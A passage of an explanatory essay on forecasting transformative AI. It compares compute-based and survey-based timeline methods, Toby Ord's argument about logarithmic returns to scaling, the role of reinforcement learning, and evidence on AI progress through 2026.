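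Epoch AI used a median slowdown of 53 and took a typical scientific paper to be about 5,600 tokens long. With that slowdown, if a model's loss is 0.2 above the floor, a judge could distinguish its output from human writing after about 470 tokens. For the output to pass as human for a whole paper, the excess loss would have to fall twelvefold, to 0.017. With Epoch AI's central value of 0.28 for β, reducing the data term that much takes about 7,000 times as much data and, if the model grows in step, about ten million times as much compute. Epoch AI's standard deviation for β is 0.05. The data required would be 1,900 times the original if β were higher by that amount, and 49,000 times if it were lower.

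There may not be enough data to train such a model. With B at Epoch AI's central value of 411, training on all 300 trillion tokens in Villalobos's estimate of usable public text would leave a data term of 0.036, twice the total allowed. Even with unlimited parameters, the model's output could be distinguished from human writing after about 2,600 tokens. The compute estimate therefore relies on synthetic data, repeated data or better methods. Epoch AI did not expect a general shortage in *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), partly because the need for data grows more slowly than compute and because developers might add synthetic data, images and video.

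A more basic objection is that the Chinchilla law comes from internet text, while the forecast is about scientific work. The forecast also extends the law over many orders of magnitude. The law's fitted floor, E, is a particular weakness. If the true unpredictability of text is 0.02 below E, a human judge can always identify the model within about 4,700 tokens, however large the model grows. *Now this is forecasting* also points out that the forecast relies on the Chinchilla fit that Besiroglu and colleagues later found to be inconsistent with its data.

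Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledged that nobody had tested the method, but argued that experiments could improve it. Researchers could measure how quickly people recognise a model's writing, or check whether the method correctly predicts the compute needed to master chess and Go. Being testable in this way is an advantage over biological anchors, but it does not make the forecast reliable until someone runs the tests.

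Epoch AI's 2023 interactive version of the model compares this requirement with projected spending, hardware and methods. Its text puts progress in methods at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, based on Erdil and Besiroglu's work on computer vision. The model multiplies this rate by a factor, taken from a staff poll, for the difference between vision and potentially transformative systems. The factor's median is about 0.66, which lowers the rate to 0.27 orders of magnitude, or 1.8-fold, a year. The technical appendix instead uses a base rate of 0.55, which matches the middle of an earlier staff estimate. The published results gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median date of 2029. Epoch AI presented them as what current trends imply, not as its own overall view.

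### The share of the way already covered

A third method extrapolates from experts' estimates of past progress and needs no scaling law. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) describes how the economist Robin Hanson used it in 2012. He asked AI experts how far the field had moved towards human-level ability over the previous 20 years, then extended the answer in a straight line. Typical answers were 5% to 10%, which implies a total of 200 to 400 years to reach human-level ability.

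Mark Xu, working from interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, examined the resources implied by a 372-year forecast from one version of Hanson's survey. If the price of compute fell tenfold every 7.7 years and the world economy grew 3.5% a year over that period, the largest training run would grow by a factor of 10^53, from GPT-3's 10^23 operations to 10^76. Cotra's estimate for the whole evolution of animal brains is 10^41 operations. Since evolution produced human intelligence, Xu rejected the forecast and concluded that experts' sense of progress must speed up as resources grow.

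Hanson's straight line is equivalent to the logarithmic formula. The compute available for AI grew about a thousandfold in the 20 years before the survey, so progress of 5 to 10 points over that period is a slope of 1.7 to 3.3 points per tenfold increase in compute. This is close to the slopes used for vision in earlier examples, but the score here is a person's impression of how much of the needed progress has been made.

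Impressions of how much progress remains can be badly misleading when inputs grow exponentially. One dollar growing at 10% a year takes about 217 years to become a billion dollars and only 24 more to become ten billion. Someone who thought that one billion was a tenth of the way to ten billion would expect the whole process to take more than 2,000 years. Xu gives the biological example of the chimpanzee, whose brain is within a factor of ten of the human brain in size, yet few people would call a chimpanzee-level AI 90% of the way to human ability.

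The argument is weaker if something other than compute limits AI progress. Someone who thinks the field lacks the right ideas could expect transformative AI to take a long time without believing that it requires 10^76 operations. But better hardware may also speed up the search for ideas, because researchers can test more of them. Epoch AI notes that methods and hardware have contributed about equally to progress in several fields, including computer chess, which would be a strange coincidence if the two were independent.

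Erdil considers extrapolation fairly reliable for tasks that AI can already do to some degree, and poor for tasks it can't yet do. A 2016 list of important AI abilities included neither programming nor mathematics. For new abilities, Erdil prefers to reason from the brain. Developers can already match a human lifetime's training compute and, for most tasks, its data, but they still lack a good enough learning algorithm. Erdil assumed that the compute needed to find one was equally likely to fall anywhere, on a logarithmic scale, between what the field had already used and 10^45 operations. This gave about a 20% chance of success by 2030, or 10% after a discount for errors in the model. The estimate doesn't require a measured scaling exponent, but the even distribution is a large assumption.

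### How the forecasts have fared

AI had not brought about a change on the scale of the industrial revolution by late 2026, so the models' inputs are easier to test than their dates. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) compares the inputs with figures that John Crox compiled from Epoch AI's data. Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of compute were close, but Cotra expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, and it improved by about 200%. The model also left out the growing length of training runs. Cotra's model and Davidson's 2023 extension of it implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, and the error in efficiency accounts for about three-quarters of the difference on a logarithmic scale.

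The table starts from GPT-3's 10^23 operations in 2020 and keeps each growth rate constant. The trends in Cotra's report level off, so its dates are later than those in the third column.

| Anchor | Median compute, 2020 methods | Reached at 3.6-fold growth | Reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^28 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Brain-sized model, short horizon | 10^32 | 2036 | 2029 |
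| Genome-sized model | 10^33 | 2038 | 2030 |
| Brain-sized model, medium horizon | 3×10^34 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Brain-sized model, long horizon | 10^37 | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra named the horizon as the largest source of uncertainty. The short-horizon and long-horizon versions differ 100,000-fold in compute, but only five years separate them at the faster rate of tenfold growth a year. Increasing the data requirement 500-fold to match the Chinchilla paper delays the date by about five years at the slower rate and under three at the faster one. The horizon and the data requirement both matter more to a forecaster who doubts that developers can keep increasing compute tenfold a year.

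When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the model's median date moved from 2043 to 2030. The original report had given less than a 10% chance to a date that early. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with many criticisms of the method but valued it for setting limits on the date. The report made a strong case that transformative AI could arrive this century, but it was a poor guide to how soon.

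Part of the method may also have worked by luck. *Open Thread 422* (2026) reports David Schneider-Joseph's objection that most of Cotra's comparisons between machines and biology, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, had little to do with machine learning in 2020. A forecaster could have used them in 2010, reached a similar compute requirement and then counted ten more years of better methods towards meeting it. Cotra's comparisons of AI models with animals that use similar amounts of computation did depend on the state of the field, but they were subjective.

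### How much depends on vision

None of the three methods uses the slope of the 2017 curve, so their dates stay the same whether a tenfold increase in images adds three points or five. Vision data curves have a small role in Cotra's third step, through the Hestness exponent. Evidence from vision about how quickly methods improve matters more.

Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain each year. Cotra slowed this to a halving every two to three years, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI. For a similar reason, Epoch AI used a multiplier with a median below one. Both adjustments were in the wrong direction. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and methods improve faster on hard ones.

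Without the adjustment, Cotra's estimate would still have been too low, closing about a third of the gap between the expected and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. Erdil and Besiroglu's later estimate for vision, a halving every nine months, would have closed about four-fifths. The figures also measure different things. Hernandez and Brown compared models trained on the same ImageNet images, while Patel and Han found that much of the gain in language models came from better data.

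In both compute models, vision evidence can change the forecast date by several years through this one input. Forecasters today have direct measurements for language models, so they have little reason to use the rate from ImageNet.

### Testing benchmark forecasts against the past

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, ran a test that the longer-range models lack. They used 38 language models and six benchmarks, fitted each forecasting method to the older models and predicted the scores of newer ones. In four of the six methods, a straight line first predicts a general measure of ability, z, and an S-shaped curve then turns it into a benchmark score:

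z = c·x + d

score = σ(e·z + f)

Here x is either the release date or the logarithm of training compute, σ is the S-shaped function that keeps the score between 0 and 100%, and the other letters are fitted constants. When x is the logarithm of compute, the first step is logarithmic scaling with compute in place of data. The other two methods predict the score directly from x.

For z, the team tried two measures. One was an Elo rating, based on people's votes between pairs of answers. The other was the first principal component, a single number that captures most of the variation across benchmarks. These were the typical errors for the best models of their time, in percentage points:

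| Route to the score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave the two best results, although across all 38 models it was a worse predictor than compute. A leading model's date probably reflects better methods as well as greater compute, while an ordinary model can come out at any time. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* similarly found that the length of task a model can complete correlated better with release date than with compute. But a forecaster who extends a trend in dates assumes that spending, hardware and methods will all keep their recent pace. Working out what happens if one of them slows still requires a model that separates them.

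Pimpale and colleagues then forecast performance on harder tests. They expected the best systems to solve 90% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For matching human experts on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, their central date was December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Both intervals extend much further after the central date than before it. The backtest covered short periods, some only two months, so its modest errors are weak evidence of how the same methods would perform ten years ahead.

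## Whether logarithmic returns mean slow progress

Compute-based forecasts assume that developers will keep multiplying their inputs. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that needing to do this should count against the technology. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he argues that a method scales badly if each equal gain requires multiplying resources by the same factor, however smooth its curve looks.

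### The case that scaling works badly

Ord starts with two graphs that OpenAI published in 2024 for o1, a "reasoning model" that works through a problem at length before it answers. They plot its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, against training compute and against the compute it uses while answering. Accuracy rises in a roughly straight line on both graphs, but the compute axes are logarithmic, so steady gains in accuracy require exponential growth in compute. Computer scientists usually treat such growth as a sign of brute force, such as trying every possible solution. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and Ord remarks that in any other field people would expect 70 times the resources to bring a visible improvement.

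The power laws that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to language models in 2020 are only slightly more encouraging. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. The compute required then grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the number of parameters as the 13th and the amount of data as the 11th. Doubling accuracy, which means halving the loss, takes about a million times the compute, 8,000 times the parameters or 2,000 times the data. The later Chinchilla curve bends away from a power law, as it would if the loss had a floor, so reaching lower losses takes even more resources than these figures imply.

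Ord thinks better methods don't change the logarithmic relationship between compute and performance. He cites an Epoch AI estimate that they cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. That lowers the constant at the front of the formula, but the next gain still requires multiplying the developer's current compute by the same factor.

Ord accepts that progress has been fast over time, but he attributes this to rapidly rising spending, which can't continue forever. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he predicted that scaling would become perhaps half as important to AI progress as it had been since 2020. He expected a little slowing in 2026 and more from 2027. This slowdown could happen even if the published scaling laws continue to hold, because his claim is about how much useful ability developers can get by adding processors.

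### Steady progress from growing inputs

When inputs grow exponentially, logarithmic returns add the same number of points every year, as the conversion formula showed. Progress then slows only to the extent that input growth slows. Ord quotes Epoch AI's estimates that training compute grew fourfold a year and that better methods made it three times as effective each year. If, for illustration, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 3 points, then compute growth adds 1.8 points a year and better methods add 1.4.

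This calculation weakens Ord's remark about the constant. Each threefold improvement adds 1.4 points, so a threefold improvement every year keeps raising the score and reducing the resources needed to reach any fixed score. Some methods may also improve the slope, as the comparison between Transformers and LSTMs suggested.

Ord's argument is stronger on how long spending can grow. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending was growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Another three years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic from roughly $40 billion a year to $2.6 trillion a year. Unless AI changes the economy enough to pay for that, growth has to slow before the end of the decade.

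The table shows how a score with a slope of 3 would change. The lower rows assume that spending stops growing and that the price of compute halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed in 2020.

| Case | Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from methods | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimates | 4 times | 3 times | 3.2 |
| Spending levels off | 1.3 times | 3 times | 1.8 |
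| Spending levels off and methods slow too | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 0.9 |

The last row is plausible because researchers need compute to test new methods. In that case, three years of progress at the current rate would take about eleven years. That is a serious slowdown, but the curve itself gives no reason to expect progress to stop.

### Longer tasks from small gains

Another reply to Ord is that small gains in accuracy matter a great deal in work with many steps. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the task. It completes n steps with probability p^n, so it has an even chance of success at a length of

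n = ln 2 / (−ln p)

If errors are independent and any error fails the task, a model with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. Raising accuracy to 99.5% gives it the same chance of completing a 138-step task. A gain of half a percentage point, which would barely show on a graph of accuracy, therefore doubles the length of task the model can complete at that success rate.

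The gain is valuable, but it isn't cheap. When the error per step, ε, is small, n is close to 0.69/ε. If ε falls as c·D^(−α), then

n ≈ (0.69/c)·D^α

A given reduction in error matters more on long tasks, but it is no easier to achieve. The length of task a model can complete still grows with data at the same small exponent as before. Going from 69 steps to 138 requires halving the error, which takes about a million times the data if α = 0.05 and about seven times if α = 0.35.

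The choice of curve matters even more for tasks with multiple steps than for a single answer. In the next table, each formula starts at 97% accuracy per step and reaches 98% with ten times the data. The entries are the number of steps at which the model has an even chance of success.

| Data multiplied by | Logarithm | Power law | Power law with a 1% error floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
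| 10 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| 100 | 69 | 52 | 46 |
| 1,000 | No limit | 78 | 55 |

The logarithmic curve reaches 100% accuracy at a thousand times the data, which would let the model complete tasks of any length. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the curve must fail around that point, and a forecaster who combines it with the formula for long tasks will predict a very rapid rise in ability just there. With the error floor, the model can't get past 69 steps, however much data it is trained on.

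Ord has used nearly the same model for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many actions. He assumes a constant chance of failure for each minute that the task would take a person. An agent that succeeds half the time on 70-minute tasks should then succeed 99% of the time on one-minute tasks. This makes the 70-minute figure look less impressive for work in which failures do serious harm. In Tremlett and Ord, he also cites an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who found that the chance of failure falls as a task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time differed by a factor of 20 from those of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, so forecasters know little about how long agents can work at high reliability.

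Agents can also notice and repair mistakes, which the formula leaves out. If an agent catches half of its errors before they do damage, it can take on tasks twice as long with the same failure rate. Error correction may be needed to explain how fast task length has grown. With an exponent of 0.05 and effective compute growing twelvefold a year, task length would grow only 13% a year. For task length to double every year, the exponent would have to be about 0.28. Fast growth in task length is therefore a sign that errors on tasks are falling much faster than pre-training loss, or that agents are getting better at recovering from them.

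### When a small gain is worth a large bill

Revenue can also rise faster than benchmark scores. A small improvement may turn a coding assistant that fails too often to earn anything into one that replaces hours of paid work. Ord allows for this in his original argument. If revenue rises steeply enough with quality, the revenue from each generation of models can fund a more expensive successor until electricity, chips or data run short.

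OpenAI has made a similar case with two graphs showing that its compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year. In Tremlett and Ord, Ord doubts that the growth in compute caused the growth in revenue. With an exponent of 0.05, tripling compute lowers the loss by only about 5%, so a 5% reduction in loss would have to triple revenue every year. He thinks it more likely that revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford. If the company had bought ten times as much compute in one of those years, he would not have expected ten times the revenue.

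Ben West, another participant, tried valuing an agent at the hourly wage of the person it replaces. An agent that can do tasks twice as long is then worth twice as much, which can't cover a cost that more than doubles. West called this an implausible simplification. One reason to agree is that ten one-day jobs don't add up to a two-week project unless somebody plans it and combines the work.

Developers only need value to stay above cost, even if it grows more slowly. Ord suggests that this is why the scaling laws impressed people who ran AI companies. A large company could afford even a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and a system that could do more than half of all human work would be worth far more than the run would cost. This economic argument explains why companies keep paying for poor returns, and so why inputs have grown for so long, but it does not show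 that the returns are better than they look.

### Does pre-training loss still track ability?

Ord's million-fold figure is arithmetically correct, but nobody knows how much halving the loss improves a model's abilities. Two of the largest developers recently published relevant data.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the pre-training loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. The paper, published in November 2026, reports the loss as perplexity, its exponential, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among. Pachocki argues that most AI techniques draw on the intelligence that comes from training one predictor on a very large body of data, so progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. He proposes that developers agree on limits based partly on this measure.

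Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 work that Ord criticises. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training. But loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, among other things.

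Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's index of general capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores on the index are 22 points apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

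Small reductions in loss can still matter. GPT-4.5, which came from a much larger pre-training run, beat GPT-4o by ten points with a loss only 3% lower. A forecaster waiting for the loss to halve would have dismissed the 3% reduction as negligible. But OpenAI may have wanted a larger gain for the money it spent. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

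In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress pre-training loss does not capture. He took 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted their scores on Epoch AI's capability index from the loss of the underlying pre-trained model and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%) happened without any improvement in pre-training loss. The result hardly changed when he measured loss on code, web text or other material. It may not hold for the leading closed models, and with only 19 models, the release date stands in for anything else that improved over those 18 months.

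Over longer periods, the two measures can diverge almost completely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pre-training loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A forecaster who watched only that loss would have concluded that progress had stalled.

Loss understated progress before 2026 and may now overstate it. Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Broad capability indices showed no such break. According to a Swedish news report, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), METR researchers later offered the hypothesis that this gap arises because models differ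 in how well they use additional output tokens.

By Kaplan's 2020 exponent, starting from a loss of 0.904, the slower rate corresponds to multiplying compute by about 1.6 each year and the faster rate to multiplying it by about 44. These factors are only illustrative, because the exponent came from ordinary text while OpenAI measured loss on its own code. But tripling compute spending each year could not produce the faster rate by itself, so if the measurements are sound, better data or methods must have contributed a great deal. Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

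### What reinforcement learning adds

In reinforcement learning, a pre-trained model attempts a problem many times, and a program or another model scores the attempts. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This neither adds documents to the pre-training set nor changes the pre-training loss, so a curve with D on its horizontal axis cannot show the resulting improvement.

The method also teaches models to use longer reasoning, so developers can increase the compute used to answer as well as the compute used to train. In OpenAI's graphs for o1, using a hundred times as much compute to answer raised accuracy on AIME from roughly 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. A tenfold increase in training compute raised it about half as much. Both gains are far larger than the 4.9 points per tenfold increase in data within JFT-300M, but they come from one mathematics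 contest, in the middle of its accuracy range.

These lines are logarithmic too. Reinforcement learning gave developers a new way to improve models, and they had spent so little on it that the first tenfold increases cost much less than a tenfold increase in pre-training. In February 2026, Ord estimated that developers could scale up reinforcement learning by about another factor of ten before it used as much compute as pre-training, and perhaps by ten again after that. He also argues that a model learns between a thousand and a million times less information per hour of this training than it does in pre-training. Pre-training provides a right answer for every token, while reinforcement learning may provide only one score for a long attempt at a problem.

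It also works best where somebody can check the answer. Ord warns that benchmarks have become less representative because developers concentrate on abilities that are both checkable and commercially important. A model can improve quickly at programming contests but much less at work that nobody can score.

For timelines, the main uncertainty is how much developers can improve the pre-trained models they already have. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider it plausible that further training of existing models could produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. If so, the cost of the next improvement in pre-training would have little effect on when such an AI arrives. They present this as a judgement and acknowledge that nobody knows to what extent further progress depends on better pre-training.

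### Progress in 2026

Ord predicted a slight slowdown in 2026, but the figures so far don't show one. The leading score on Epoch AI's capability index rose from 156.2 in February to 162.5 in June, or about 18 points a year. Ivanov gives Epoch AI's trend for leading models as 16.6 points a year. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so the difference between these rates is not evidence of acceleration. Ord's main prediction was about 2027 and later, which these figures can't test.

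Progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had access to internal data and thought that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

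Outside readers have proposed less dramatic explanations. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with later additions) points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. This fits Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up*, which links the earlier acceleration across the industry to reasoning models. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that the data also fit well with a sudden jump at Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one.

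In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a similar explanation for OpenAI's falling loss, arguing that the company had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then released the accumulated improvements together. Averaged from February 2024 to November 2026, the loss fell about 0.06 a year, nearly three times the old rate rather than seven times.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. A delayed benefit from reinforcement learning raises the pace once, but if AI is speeding up research, the pace can keep rising because each better model helps produce the next. In the earlier example with a slope of 3, doubling the speed of research would turn a threefold yearly gain from methods into a ninefold one, raising the contribution of methods from 1.4 to 2.9 points a year. Ord himself named self-improvement as a possible way around poor returns. The public data cover too few models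 to distinguish the two explanations.

The size of the training runs is stronger evidence against a simple reading of the scaling curves. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, had each used less than 10^26 operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. By Ord's figures, GPT-4 used 2×10^25 operations, so these models used less than five times as much. With unchanged methods and an exponent of 0.05, five times the compute lowers the loss by less than 8%. Most of the difference between GPT-4 and these models must therefore have come from better data, methods and later training. But Anthropic's total compute bill was growing fourfold a year, and some of it paid for the experiments behind those improvements.

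A shortage of data could still slow progress. Patel and Han note that developers train leading models on up to 100 times more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends, to keep running costs down. They expect the main source of improvement in pre-training to stall if synthetic data proves a poor substitute for new text, though they know of no particular reason to think it will. Automated researchers could speed progress up, however. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that much of the past improvement in training data came from trying different selections and measuring the results, which automated researchers could do much faster.

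Patel, a podcaster, has since shortened his timeline. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was the speed of progress in mathematics. That progress is good evidence of what current methods can do with checkable problems, but Ord's warning about benchmarks applies here because computers can't verify most other work the way they can verify a proof.

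Ege Erdil expects AI progress to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself beyond every human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Patel and Erdil had seen the same year of progress, so the recent record is consistent with forecasts a decade apart.

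### What carries over from image recognition

The same arithmetic as in the 2017 curve applies to language models. Vision models also gave an early example of pre-training gains that didn't carry over to useful ability. In the experiments that Abnar and colleagues gathered, performance on some downstream tasks stopped improving while pre-training accuracy kept rising.

Reinforcement learning is less useful for image classifiers than for language models. Checking a solution is often easier than writing one, so a language model can learn from its own successful attempts. A classifier gives a single short answer that can only be checked against the right label, and ordinary training already uses that label directly. A classifier also gains little from working on a photograph for longer, whereas a language model can use extra time to try another approach to a proof.

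The formula for long tasks also needs care, because errors can come in clusters. A driving system makes thousands of visual judgements on a short trip, but halving its error rate would not necessarily double the distance it can drive safely. Its camera records many frames of the same cyclist, and a model that misses the cyclist in one frame will probably miss the same cyclist in the next. The error rate per frame is therefore a poor guide to how often clusters of errors occur. A forecaster would need to count failures per mile, which no benchmark of separate photographs measures.
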